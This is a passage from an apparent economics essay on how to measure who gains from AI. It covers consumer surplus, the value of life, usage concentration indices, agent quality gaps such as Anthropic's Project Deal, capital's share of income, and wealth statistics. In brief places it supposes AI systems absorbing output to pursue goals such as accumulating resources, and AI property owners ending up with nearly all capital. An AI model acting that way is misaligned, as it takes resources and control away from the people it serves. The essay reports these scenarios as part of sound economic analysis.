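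The $183 billion total is a poor measure of who benefits because the gains are so concentrated. In the March survey, 12% of users refused even $500. Counting each of them at exactly $500 adds $60 to the mean, so about one user in eight accounts for roughly half of the total. The typical user's gain is under $140 a year. The total also depends on the highest offer. If those who refused $500 would have accepted no less than $1,000, the mean would be about $60 higher.

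Forecasts from the summer of 2026 put the value much higher. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a median expert forecast of $450 a month for the average American user in 2026, and $1,500 a month in 2030 if AI progresses rapidly. The institute's own survey used higher offers, which may explain much of the difference from $124.50. The report also cites experiments from 2019 that valued search engines at $17,530 a year, email at $8,414 and digital maps at $3,648. The total, nearly $30,000, can exceed a person's disposable income because people can demand any sum to give something up, whatever they could afford to pay for it. Adding the three values also ignores that each service would be worth less to someone who still had the others. People can't spend any of this surplus on rent either.

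Surplus can also include gains that cancel out across people. A freelance translator might refuse $500 to give up AI for a month because her competitors would still have it. If everyone gave it up together, she might lose much less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people who use AI at work value it more, which is consistent with this effect but also with the simpler explanation that AI is useful at work. Their estimate also doesn't subtract harms such as compulsive use or lost skills. The experts on the forecasting panel expect average life satisfaction worldwide to rise only from 5.44 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, even if AI progresses rapidly, so a government could measure a large rise in surplus but little change in reported wellbeing.

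### Reading gains from the value of staying alive

Trammell thinks a perfect GDP-B survey would solve the standard problem of new goods, but that real GDP has a deeper fault. In his example, an economy produces only food, and 5% more of it each year, until somebody invents the string quartet. Food output keeps growing at 5%, but the number of performances grows by only 1% a year. People can get only so much satisfaction from food, so as it becomes abundant they shift their spending to music, and measured growth falls towards 1%. Real GDP eventually becomes lower than if nobody had invented the quartet, even though people have just as much food and also have music. This happens because people's spending shares change as they grow richer, so better data on new goods would not fix it.

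In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and the Stanford economist Chad Jones (2026) therefore propose looking at how much people value being alive, rather than at the goods they consume. They use the value of a statistical life, which economists usually infer from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. If workers each want $1,000 more a year to accept one additional death per 10,000 workers, 10,000 of them together receive $10 million for one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

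A person who dies loses all the wellbeing she could expect from the rest of her life. If *W* is that expected wellbeing and *m* is the wellbeing she gets from one more dollar of spending, the value of her life in dollars is *V* = *W*/*m*, so *W* = *V* × *m*. Economists can't observe *m* directly, but they can infer how fast it changes from how people save. At an interest rate *i*, someone who discounts the future at a rate *ρ* will save until the value of an extra dollar falls by *i* − *ρ* a year. The growth of lifetime wellbeing is then

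*g*(*W*) = *g*(*V*) + *ρ* − *i*.

For the United States from 1940 to 2024, Trammell and Jones put the growth in *V* at 6.0% a year, *ρ* at 1% and *i* at 4.7%. This implies that lifetime wellbeing grew by 2.3% a year, or nearly sevenfold in total. A second series, which assumes that the value of life rises in line with income, gives about a fivefold increase, while the usual calculation from consumption gives only a doubling. The formula needs no price index and in principle covers antibiotics, cleaner air and political freedom as well as purchases. The paper gives an example, repeated in Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, of Nathan Rothschild, the richest man in the world in the 1830s, who died at 58 of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. Extra spending on the goods available in 1836 could not have made up for the lack of antibiotics.

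The result is fragile, as Trammell and Jones acknowledge. Each percentage point added to the interest rate takes a point off estimated annual growth in wellbeing. Their baseline rate is one point above the return on US Treasury bills. If the rate is four points above that return instead, lifetime wellbeing has fallen by more than half since 1940. Even at the baseline rate, it falls by 0.5% a year from 1980 to 2024, a period that includes personal computers, the internet and smartphones. That decline may reflect the data more than actual changes in American life, because the value of life comes from a study of wages up to 1980 and from a government figure for 2024, and any mismatch between the two would distort the trend.

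Estimates of the value of life also vary widely between studies. Payson, Dwyer and Payson (2026), in *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life*, argue that taking the median of such different results creates an illusion of consensus. An error in the estimates would affect the growth rate only if it changed over time. People might also fear death more for reasons unrelated to how good their lives are. Trammell and Jones give the example of a loss of belief in heaven.

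The method has two further weaknesses for judging who benefits from AI. It tracks the growth of wellbeing for a typical person but can't compare levels between people, because nobody observes *m* for a rich person and a poor one on the same scale. It also draws much of its evidence from wages in dangerous jobs, which machines might take over. If they do, researchers would have to rely on what people pay for safer cars or better medical care.

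### Goods that stay scarce

Some goods can't become abundant no matter how productive machines are. Trammell suggests that natural beaches, historical artefacts, cleared flight paths for private jets and the human touch might stay in fixed supply. He gives about a one in three chance that such goods will permanently hold back measured growth before it rises tenfold.

If a coast has room for only 1,000 houses and everyone's income doubles, the same people will probably live in them, at higher prices. A household that wants one gains only if its income rises relative to other bidders' incomes. Economists call goods positional when their value depends on having more or better than other people, as with a place at the most selective school in a city. Admitting one child means rejecting another, so total consumption of these places can't rise. If Easterlin is right about social comparison, much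 ordinary consumption is partly positional too.

A consumption measure can record who lives on the coast and who attends the school. But it would be a mistake to convert everyone's spending into real consumption with a price index dominated by cheap AI services, and conclude that people priced out of the coast and the school had become several times better off.

### Output that never reaches people

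Consumption has a clear advantage over GDP if much of what an economy produces never reaches people. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a chapter of the NBER volume, Korinek and Lockwood describe two stages of transformative AI. In the first, human work loses importance but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems absorb a growing share of output for purposes other than human consumption. This could happen because a few owners who already consume all they want reinvest nearly everything, or because the AI systems pursue goals such as accumulating resources.

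In the model of the second stage, an AI entity owns all the capital. Suppose its capital grows from 100 to 125 over a year, and it uses 5 for its own purposes. If the government takes 4% of the remaining 120, people consume 4.8 and the other 115.2 becomes next year's capital, so both capital and human consumption grow by about 15% a year. Without the tax, capital would grow by 20% a year and people would consume nothing.

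Korinek and Lockwood call this a harvesting problem, because every unit taken now leaves less capital to grow. In their simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at around 4%. The best rate is higher if capital yields a high return and people strongly prefer steady consumption to a little now and a great deal later. In one of their examples, it is about 11%.

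A government that watched GDP would prefer the untaxed economy because it grows faster, while one that watched human consumption would see that nobody gets anything from it. But consumption this year can't show whether people will share in the capital later. Two countries could consume the same amount while one reinvests on behalf of its citizens and the other's capital belongs to a few people who will never share it. Their consumption statistics would match until the first country began to pay out. The same problem affects Meyer and Sullivan's result. If a billionaire's shares rise by $1 billion and she still spends $5 million a year, her gain adds nothing to consumption inequality, although she can now buy companies, newspapers or political influence that she couldn't before.

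### A standard of living that can end

Consumption in one year is also a poor guide to consumption in the next. People who live on transfers have no labour to withhold if the payments stop. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, discuss whether a universal basic income could last when recipients lack that leverage. They think the worry that it could not may be too fatalistic, since every developed country already supports the elderly, the disabled and the destitute.

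An economist might also reply that people value security and can buy it if they receive enough cash. They could put part of a basic income into bonds, voting or non-voting shares, or a family farm. Someone who preferred to rely on the next payment could spend everything. On this view, a government that hands out assets instead of cash is choosing for people, much as it does when it gives them food stamps.

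Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the reply might fail. People may save too little, or invest badly, because they are used to a world in which they can earn a living. Widely held capital may protect everyone from domination by a few owners, but someone buying a few shares has no reason to consider the benefit to her neighbours. Some kinds of security may be cheaper to provide collectively, as policing is, especially if only large investors can buy into private AI firms. The reply also works only if the payments are large enough to save from and nobody withdraws them before people have built up savings.

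Even if people could buy all the security they wanted, consumption statistics would not count it, because they treat buying shares and bonds as saving. A family that spends $40,000 of a $50,000 basic income and invests the rest would appear worse off than a neighbour who spends all $50,000 and has nothing to live on if the payments stop.

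## Does access to AI count as a share of its gains?

Another way to judge who benefits from AI is to count who can use it. If a family in Lagos and a family in Los Angeles both get free medical advice from the same chatbot, both gain something useful, even though their incomes haven't risen and they own no part of the company that runs it. On this view, a country shares the gains from AI by making sure everyone can use it. The research organisation GovAI lists access, alongside resources and profits, among the things that AI developers could share. This view suits AI companies because they would spread the benefits simply by finding more customers, but that is not a reason to reject it.

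Researchers can measure access by the number of users, use per person, the quality of the models people use, or the computing power they consume, and the results depend heavily on which measure they choose.

### Users, use per head and computing power

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) reports that India has the most weekly users of any country, about twice as many as in January, but India also has the largest population. Anthropic compares each country's use of its Claude models with the level expected from the country's working-age population. In its 2025 figures, Singapore's use was 4.6 times the expected level, India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's was 0.2 times. Anthropic also found that 1% higher GDP per head went with 0.7% higher use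 per head, so a country twice as rich would have about 60% higher use per head.

It is unclear whether poorer countries are catching up in AI use. OpenAI says they are, and names Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica as the countries that climbed furthest in its ranking of messages per person in the second quarter of 2026. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English*, reports that most ChatGPT users on consumer plans now use languages other than English. For Claude, however, Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that the top 20 countries' share of per-capita use had risen from 45% to 48%. Tarre (2026), in *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says*, reports that Australia now ranks first, with more than six times the use expected for its population.

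Both companies could be right about their own products. But the map in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) shows only ranks, and a country can climb from 60th to 50th while the leader pulls further ahead in messages per person. The data also exclude business accounts and the coding tool Codex, so they probably miss much of the heaviest use.

A count of users also gives the same weight to someone who asks for a recipe and someone who has software built. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that Opus, the company's most capable type of model, served 54% of sessions in Claude Code, a programming tool, but only 10% of ordinary conversations. Work conversations on tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as those from the worst-paid third. But tokens are a poor measure of value. Conversations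 on pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many as those on statistical assistants' tasks, and a short warning about combining two drugs may be worth more than a long table.

### The IMF's concentration index

Fan and Nguyen (2026) estimate how much time AI saves, and in which occupations, to find out who benefits from its use. Their International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, uses five samples of about a million Claude conversations each, from January 2025 to February 2026. Anthropic's software matches each conversation with a task in a US catalogue of occupations, and Claude estimates how long the task would take with and without AI.

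Their AI concentration index orders a country's occupations from lowest to highest pay and shows whether the saved time falls near the top or the bottom. The formula is

*ACI* = (2/*μ*) × [*g*₁*e*₁(*R*₁ − ½) + *g*₂*e*₂(*R*₂ − ½) + …],

where *g* is an occupation's share of the saved time, *e* is its share of workers, *R* is its position on the wage ladder from 0 to 1, and *μ* is the sum of all the *g* × *e*. Suppose food service, administration and software each employ a third of workers and receive 10%, 20% and 70% of the saved time. Their positions are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, and the index is 0.4. An index of 1 would mean that all the savings go to the very top.

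High-income countries average between 0.4 and 0.5 on the index, while many of the poorest are close to 1.0. The United States scores 0.49, Kenya 0.78, India 0.84 and Tanzania 0.98. Professionals are 23% of American workers but account for 84% of the saved time. Use is broadening in some countries. The index fell in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026, compared with 32 of 108 in the previous three months. It fell faster where English is an official language, perhaps because models were trained on more of those countries' laws, textbooks and business documents. The difference was only about 0.004 points per quarter, which would take nearly 30 years to add up to the gap between Tanzania and the United States.

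A score near 1.0 partly reflects a country's job market. If all AI use falls in one top occupation, the index is 0.95 when that occupation employs 5% of workers and 0.75 when it employs 25%, even if people use AI in the same way. In 20 of the 81 countries with data for all three country-level samples, every classified conversation fell in a single occupational group. To protect privacy, Anthropic also withholds tasks with very few conversations in a country, which probably makes use look narrower where few people have Claude.

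The formula also counts an occupation's size twice, because it multiplies the occupation's share of saved time, which already reflects its size, by its share of workers. If every occupation's share of the savings matched its share of workers, the index should be zero, but with American employment figures it would be about 0.11. A standard concentration index calculated from the paper's American figures is 0.44, not 0.49. The error is too small to change the contrast between rich and poor countries.

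A more serious problem for judging who benefits is that the index uses the occupation associated with the task, not the user's own. If a Kenyan farmer asks Claude to check a land contract, the index records a gain for a professional. The spread of expert help to poorer people can therefore look like a benefit to the experts.

### Time worth $2.7 trillion

Fan and Nguyen also convert the saved time into money, a measure they call the labour cost equivalent. For each task, they multiply the number of conversations by the hours saved in each and by the occupation's hourly wage. In their example, people use AI to modify existing software 34.2 million times a week and save 3.24 hours each time. At the American wage of $50.89 an hour, that is $5.64 billion a week, or $293 billion a year. Adding up all tasks at each country's own wages gives $2.7 trillion a year for 86 countries, or 3.4% of their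 combined GDP. The gains equal 4.2% of GDP in high-income countries, roughly 0.6% in middle-income ones and 0.1% in low-income ones.

Much of the total depends on a guess about how many conversations people have. Fan and Nguyen take an outside estimate of 18.9 million monthly Claude users and assume that half are active each day and have three conversations, which makes about 200 million a week. Assuming Claude has a quarter of the professional market, they estimate 800 million a week for all AI tools. Other assumptions put the total anywhere from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion, and the paper's table of scenarios gives $2.9 trillion for the middle case. Varying the hours saved within their confidence intervals moves the total only between $2.5 trillion and $2.9 trillion. But those intervals narrow as the number of conversations grows, so they don't show whether Claude consistently overestimates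 the savings.

Some of the saved time was never paid work. About 96% of the classified conversations match an occupational task, but Anthropic's June report labels around 35% of weekday conversations and nearly half of weekend ones as personal. Helping a student with coursework counts as saving 2.5 hours of an educator's time, whether or not the student would have hired a tutor.

Even accurate figures for hours and wages would not show who gains. If AI saves an accountant an hour, she might go home early, or her employer might give her more work, charge its clients less or dismiss her. The labour cost equivalent is the same in all four cases, and it leaves out subscription fees, energy and data centres. The measure would become even less useful after transformative AI. If competition from machines pushed an hourly wage from $25 to $3, the measured gain from each hour saved would fall by 88%,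 even though AI did just as much.

### Who has agents, and how many

Conversations are also becoming a smaller part of what AI does. An AI agent carries out a multi-step task for someone, such as disputing a bill or finding a flat. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, argue that people can differ in whether they have agents, how good the agents are, and how many they can run. To have access, a person must live where a company sells the product and be able to afford it, operate it and use it in a language they know.

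An agent's quality covers its intelligence, speed, reliability, behaviour and the tools it can use. An agent that can log in to a bank and move money is more useful than one that can only explain how to do it. Sharp and colleagues expect companies to sell better agents to customers who pay more, and warn that governments might allow only weaker versions to be exported.

There are good reasons for some differences in the quality of AI that people can use. Because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in April 2026, to help them secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The selected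 organisations had a head start of about two months, but giving everyone access immediately would have given it to criminals too.

The number of agents may come to matter most, since someone who runs a hundred of them is closer to an employer than to a person with a good tool. By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). But more agents don't always achieve more. Sharp and colleagues cite evidence that returns can fall sharply when the agents are alike, and Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced.

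Sharp and colleagues suggest measuring these gaps by tracking how many people in each income group use agents, testing free and premium agents on the same tasks, and having stronger and weaker agents negotiate with each other.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents trade their belongings in four versions of the same market. In two versions, each person was randomly assigned an agent running on either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was $12. A seller who switched to Opus therefore left the buyer $2.68 worse off, even though the buyer's agent hadn't changed.

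People with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage and rated their deals as just as fair, so neither a count of users nor a satisfaction survey would have revealed it. If everyone had the better agent, much of the advantage in haggling would cancel out. But Opus users also completed about two more deals each, and some of that benefit might remain, since both sides can gain from a trade. Nobody in the experiment haggled in person, so it can't show whether Haiku users would have done better without an agent. Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), again found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

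### Access as an entitlement

If people without good agents lose out to people with them, there is a case for guaranteeing everyone some minimum access. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", which would treat agents as what the philosopher John Rawls called a primary good, something people need whatever their aims in life. Everyone would be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, though some people could have better agents or more of them. A government could run a public agent or subsidise private ones, but relying on a single provider might lock citizens in.

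OpenAI makes a similar argument in a policy paper summarised in The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. It compares wider access to AI with campaigns for literacy and with bringing electricity and the internet to remote places. The literacy comparison is generous, because people keep the ability to read, while a provider can withdraw their access to AI. Electricity is closer, but a poor household on the grid gets the same current as a rich one, while a free AI model may be much worse than a paid one. OpenAI doesn't treat wide use as sufficient either, and warns that gains could concentrate in a few firms "even as the technology itself becomes more powerful and widely used".

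Universal basic compute would guarantee a quantity of computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in a 2024 podcast interview that everyone might receive a slice of a future model's computing power, which they could use, sell or give away. A person who sold her slice would in effect have a basic income that rose and fell with the price of computing. If that price dropped by 90%, the slice could do as much work as before but would cover only a tenth as much of her rent. If pay converges on computing costs, as in Restrepo's analysis, a slice able to do one person's job would sell for roughly one person's wage, so a slice would have to be about that large to replace a salary.

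### How much of the gain reaches the user

Someone with excellent access may still get little from it, as the median American user's valuation of about $11 a month suggests. A chatbot can tell a farmer which fertiliser to buy, but he gains nothing if he has no credit to buy it. Sen used the term "conversion factors" for the circumstances that determine what a person can do with a good. In *5 investments to close the gap between AI wealth and welfare*, Eastwood describes a similar argument by the economist Roberto Rigobon and his colleague Isabella Loaiza. They argue that cars became central to modern life only after societies built roads and introduced traffic laws, licences and insurance, and that AI needs comparable investment in infrastructure, training and labour standards.

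The seller may also take most of the value. Suppose an AI bookkeeper saves a shopkeeper $100 a month and costs $20, which leaves her a consumer surplus of $80. If the seller raises the price to $95, her surplus falls to $5, but the usage figures don't change because she still uses the tool every day. Many users probably keep most of the surplus for now. In India, for example, OpenAI is finding it hard to turn users into paying subscribers. But Sharp and colleagues note that companies may offer cheap basic agents to attract users, and could then charge more for better ones.

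Defenders of access can reply that no other benefit spreads so fast or so cheaply. ChatGPT reached a billion people in less than four years without any government having to pass a law or raise a tax. Paying a billion people even $1 a day would cost $365 billion a year. For someone who has never been able to afford a lawyer or a tutor, a free chatbot today may be worth more than the promise of a dividend in 2040.

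This argument is stronger for free chatbots than for agents. An agent that works for hours can use far more computing power than a chatbot answering a question, so giving everyone a hundred agents would be expensive. Free access also lasts only as long as the company chooses to offer it, whereas a user who owned shares in the company would still have them after the free service ended.

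## What does ownership of capital show?

Owning capital may be a more lasting claim on AI's gains than free access, but today it says little about most people's incomes, because most people live on wages. It would say more as the capital share rose. A household's share of national income is

*y* = (1 − *α*)*ℓ* + *αk*,

where *α* is the capital share, *ℓ* is the household's share of all pay and *k* is its share of all capital. Take a household that earns 1% of a village's wages and owns 0.1% of its capital. With a capital share of 40%, it gets 0.64% of the village's income, nearly all from work. With a capital share of 90% it gets 0.19%, and at 100% it gets 0.1%, which is its ownership share. Anyone who knew who owned the capital would then know who received the income before tax.

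### Hammers and hands

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) think AI could raise capital's share of income most of the way to 100%. They start from Thomas Piketty's 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*. Piketty argued that inequality keeps growing unless redistribution or a shock such as a war interrupts it, because rich people save more and earn higher returns.

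Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so each extra hammer earns its owner less. Plentiful hammers also make workers more productive, which raises wages. Rich families who accumulated capital therefore pushed down the return on it. Capital's share of income in developed countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%.

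The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how readily firms swap workers for machines. In the standard model, if capital per worker grows by a factor *x*, the ratio of capital income to labour income is multiplied by *x* to the power (*σ* − 1)/*σ*. Suppose capital's share of income starts at 40% and capital per worker grows a hundredfold. If *σ* is 0.5, the capital share falls below 1%. If *σ* is 2, it rises to 87%. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, cited by Trammell and Patel, found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States.

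If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, their owners could keep adding more without needing workers to run them. The share of income going to capital would then rise towards 100%.

### Who owns the capital now

Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They first gave 0.83 for wealth, from a bank's report that is now offline. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If everyone held their wealth in the same index fund and capital's share of income reached 100%, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75.

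How much people benefit also depends on what they own. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but a cheap house in Kansas City doesn't help produce chips, robots or energy, and it isn't a luxury the very rich would bid for. Shares in companies are more likely to gain value, but far fewer people own many of them.

| American households, by wealth | Part of all publicly traded stock held by households, 2023 |
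|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorer half | 1% |

If everyone within each group owned the same amount, the Gini for stock would be 0.90. Apart from rounding, this is a lower bound, because dividing a group's stock equally among its members can only reduce the Gini. Trammell and Patel warn that it is not a lower bound, but they rightly conclude that the true figure is probably well above 0.9.

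Stock ownership remains concentrated. International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026) reports that the richest 1% still own more than half of the stock. *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (Beren, 2026) reports that the share of families owning no stock, even through a retirement account, rose from 42% in 2022 to 44% by 2025. Among the 19% of families who held shares directly, the median holding was $30,000 and the mean was $524,300.

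Private firms are even harder for ordinary savers to invest in. Their share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise mainly to the growing importance of technology that outsiders can't value and that a firm can't describe publicly without harming itself. The 19% covers all kinds of private firms, so it doesn't measure how much AI wealth ordinary savers can't invest in.

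Trammell sounds less worried in Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*. He points out that publicly traded companies still make up well over 80% of the market value of sizeable US companies, and he expects OpenAI and Anthropic to sell shares to the public before long. Savers who own Microsoft shares already indirectly own a little of OpenAI.

### How fortunes could pull apart

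In Trammell and Patel's illustration, the income Gini might settle at around 0.95 after full automation if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep rising above 0.95, because some people would save more and earn higher returns.

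Small differences in returns and saving rates compound. Someone who earns 8% a year on $100,000 and reinvests nine-tenths of the return has about $3.2 million after 50 years, while someone who earns 5% and reinvests half has $344,000.

On a rival view, people's wealth rankings would stop changing. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an essay from the blog No Set Gauge, in which everybody has equally good AI investment advice and so earns the same return. Trammell and Patel agree that advice would become equally good for anyone spending the same amount on it. But people would still save at different rates, and only large investors could invest in some private deals.

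The ranking of the richest also changes as founders of new companies overtake old families and heirs waste what they inherit. Trammell and Patel think both would happen less if AI systems founded the companies and family trusts stopped heirs from spending the money. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, doubts that people want to accumulate wealth forever, and notes that past tycoons eventually built libraries. Trammell replies that a few people who did would be enough, since their wealth would outgrow everyone else's. That may be right over centuries, but in the first decades after full automation, deaths, divorces and bad investments could still change the ranking considerably.

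### Would the capital share really approach 100%?

The argument depends on labour ceasing to be a bottleneck, but people may keep paying for human work. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026) points to Starbucks, which could have removed most of the labour from its shops years ago. Imas told Patel about an experiment in which people paid real money for an art print and valued it much more if a person had made it than if an AI had. The human-made print lost much of its value when there were 500 copies.

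Trammell sets out how strong this objection could be in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose a person's satisfaction is

*u* = 10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*)),

where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* the quantity of human-made ones. Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and people only one. Yet if *L* stays at 1 while *K* grows, spending moves to the human-made goods, because people have had their fill of the others. Machine-made goods take 91% of spending when *K* is 1, 48% when *K* is 5 and about 1% when *K* is 10.

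Trammell replies that the model wrongly keeps the range of machine-made goods fixed. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would tire of more horses, cheese and yurts and spend everything on singers, but people invented cars and telephones instead. Human-made goods also take time to enjoy, so a rich person may skip a free concert if something better is on at home. The Mongolian example is not decisive, because until now people have had to help make the new goods too. History therefore doesn't show how much people will value human work once machines can make everything else without it.

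In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could greatly raise capital's share of income, but argues that the share need not reach 100% because fast progress also makes machines obsolete fast. If an AI chip loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, a new chip has to earn 33% a year to be worth buying. If returns drop below that, investors stop adding capital, and capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%.

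The difference matters most for people who own little. At a capital share of 70%, the household in the village would still get four-fifths of its income from work. It would earn more from its assets than from wages only once the capital share passed 91%. If Albrecht is right, ownership statistics would describe the rich well but most other people badly.

A shortage of land for factories and data centres could also slow accumulation. An opinion article in Fair Observer describes counties where the grid can't supply more power without a decade of upgrades. Trammell and Patel argue that natural resources earn only about 5% of world income and that this share shows few signs of rising soon, though they expect it to rise if robot factories eventually fill the planet. Scarce land would change which owners held valuable assets, but it would not make ownership less important.

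### Taxes could separate owning from spending

Trammell and Patel conclude that a global and steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Albrecht objects that the tax would hurt workers. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they save less when capital is taxed, so workers end up with fewer machines and lower wages. International agreement would not prevent this, because savers can spend their money instead of moving it abroad. His objection is strong during a transition in which most people still earn wages, but much weaker once hardly anyone does.

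Zvi's *Dos Capital* reports that another economist, Tom Holden, thinks only inequality in consumption matters and would tax consumption instead. Trammell and Patel later added a note conceding that a flat consumption tax, paid back to everyone in equal amounts, would not discourage saving, but they point out that capital would still end up owned by very few people. Accurate figures for a country with such a tax could show fairly equal consumption and extremely unequal ownership of capital.

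Zvi raises a more basic doubt about whether people would keep the capital. He thinks AI systems with the right to own property would invest better than people do and end up with nearly all of it. Shares are also worth something only while courts and governments enforce the owner's rights. Trammell and Patel, by contrast, think democracy could survive the loss of workers' bargaining power, though they admit that arranging this would take some imagination.

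### How economists measure wealth

Researchers find out who owns what in three main ways. One is to ask people, as the Federal Reserve has done every three years since 1989 in its Survey of Consumer Finances. The survey deliberately leaves out anyone on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans, and it relies on business owners to guess what their firms are worth.

Researchers can instead estimate wealth from the income reported on tax returns. If a household reports $10,000 of interest and bonds pay 2%, it presumably owns $500,000 of bonds. But if its bonds pay 5%, it owns only $200,000, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed rate. The founder of an AI company that pays no dividends may report almost no income from which to estimate their wealth.

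Distributional national accounts start instead with the official total for each kind of asset. Statisticians divide that total among households using surveys and tax data, so that household wealth adds up to the national figure. The Federal Reserve publishes a version every quarter. The three methods differ in what they include.

| | Federal Reserve survey | Estimates from tax returns | Federal Reserve's distributional accounts |
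|---|---|---|---|
| Employer pensions that promise a fixed income | Left out | Usually only the part with money set aside | Included |
| Social Security | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Shares in private firms | Owner's estimate | Estimated from reported profits | Estimated market value |
| Assets the government owns | Left out | Left out | Left out |

All three can miss money that people hide abroad. They also cover what Americans own anywhere in the world, so they leave out the share of American companies that foreigners own.

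Even with these gaps, wealth data show changes that income data miss. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) reports that American families' median income rose 7% after inflation between 2022 and 2025 while the mean fell 6%, and concludes that income inequality fell slightly. ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) reports that over the same years, stock market gains made families headed by someone aged 75 or older the wealthiest in the country, while the youngest families' wealth declined. Some of the gap between old and young is harmless, since older people have had longer to save. Low wealth also doesn't always mean poor prospects, since a medical student with large debts has less wealth than a beggar with none.

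### Is a pension wealth?

Suppose a retired teacher will receive a pension of $30,000 a year for 20 years. A shopkeeper of the same age has no pension but has saved about $446,000, which at 3% interest will pay him the same amount over the same period. The survey counts his savings as wealth but not her pension, although they can live equally well.

Leaving out Social Security, the US public pension, has a larger effect because nearly everyone has a claim to it. Sylvain Catherine and his co-authors found that the share of wealth at the top has changed little in three decades once these claims are counted, according to an article in City Journal. Social Security then makes up about half of the wealth of the bottom 90%. For example, if the richest tenth own $70 of every $100 and everyone else owns $30, adding another $30 in public pensions for everyone else would cut the top tenth's share from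 70% to 54%. The drop would be slightly smaller if the rich have pensions too.

There is a good case for including pensions in measures of wealth when comparing how securely people live today. Workers who expect a public pension have less reason to save, so a country can look unequal because its generous pensions protect people well.

The case is weaker for a world of transformative AI. Nobody can sell a Social Security claim, and Congress can reduce it. Benefits are funded mainly by a tax on wages, and that revenue would dry up just as more people came to need the benefits. The value of a fixed pension also depends on interest rates, which Trammell and Patel expect to be many times higher than 5% after full automation. At 30%, the teacher's pension would be worth only about $99,000. Wealth statistics that included pensions would then show her losing three-quarters of what she had, though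 she received the same cheque every month.

### Shares, prices and purchases

Market values move for reasons that have little to do with what an asset produces. Bloomberg's *US Household Net Worth Rebounds in Second Quarter on Stock Rally* (2025) reports that American households' net worth rose by $7.1 trillion in the second quarter of 2025, with $5.5 trillion of that coming from their shares. By the end of the year, stocks made up a record 33% of household wealth, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in early 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). If investors lost faith in AI companies, measured wealth would fall by trillions of dollars before any data centres closed.

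An asset's price can move in the opposite direction from the income it pays. A share that pays $5 a year forever is worth $100 when the interest rate is 5%. If AI doubles the payment to $10 but pushes the interest rate to 20%, the share is worth $50. Its owner appears half as rich even though she receives twice the income. Her fraction of the company hasn't changed, which is a good reason to record ownership shares as well as dollar values. But fractions of an AI company, a taxi firm and a flat can't be added up without putting a price on each.

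A fraction of something can also be worth very little. Someone who owns 10% of a translation agency still owns 10% after its customers switch to a free AI model. Even AI hardware wears out or goes out of date quickly. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the graphics chips used for AI lose 30% of their value a year, so if a trust held $1 million of them and bought no more, its chips would be worth about $168,000 after five years.

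A family's share of the world's capital can fall while its life gets much better. If that share shrank by nine-tenths while the income from all capital grew a hundredfold, the family would earn ten times as much from its capital. Zvi sees nothing wrong with one person having a million dollars and a nice apartment while another owns the Andromeda galaxy, but he worries that great wealth turns into power. Ownership is a poor guide to power too, because some company shares carry no votes.

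### Countries without AI assets

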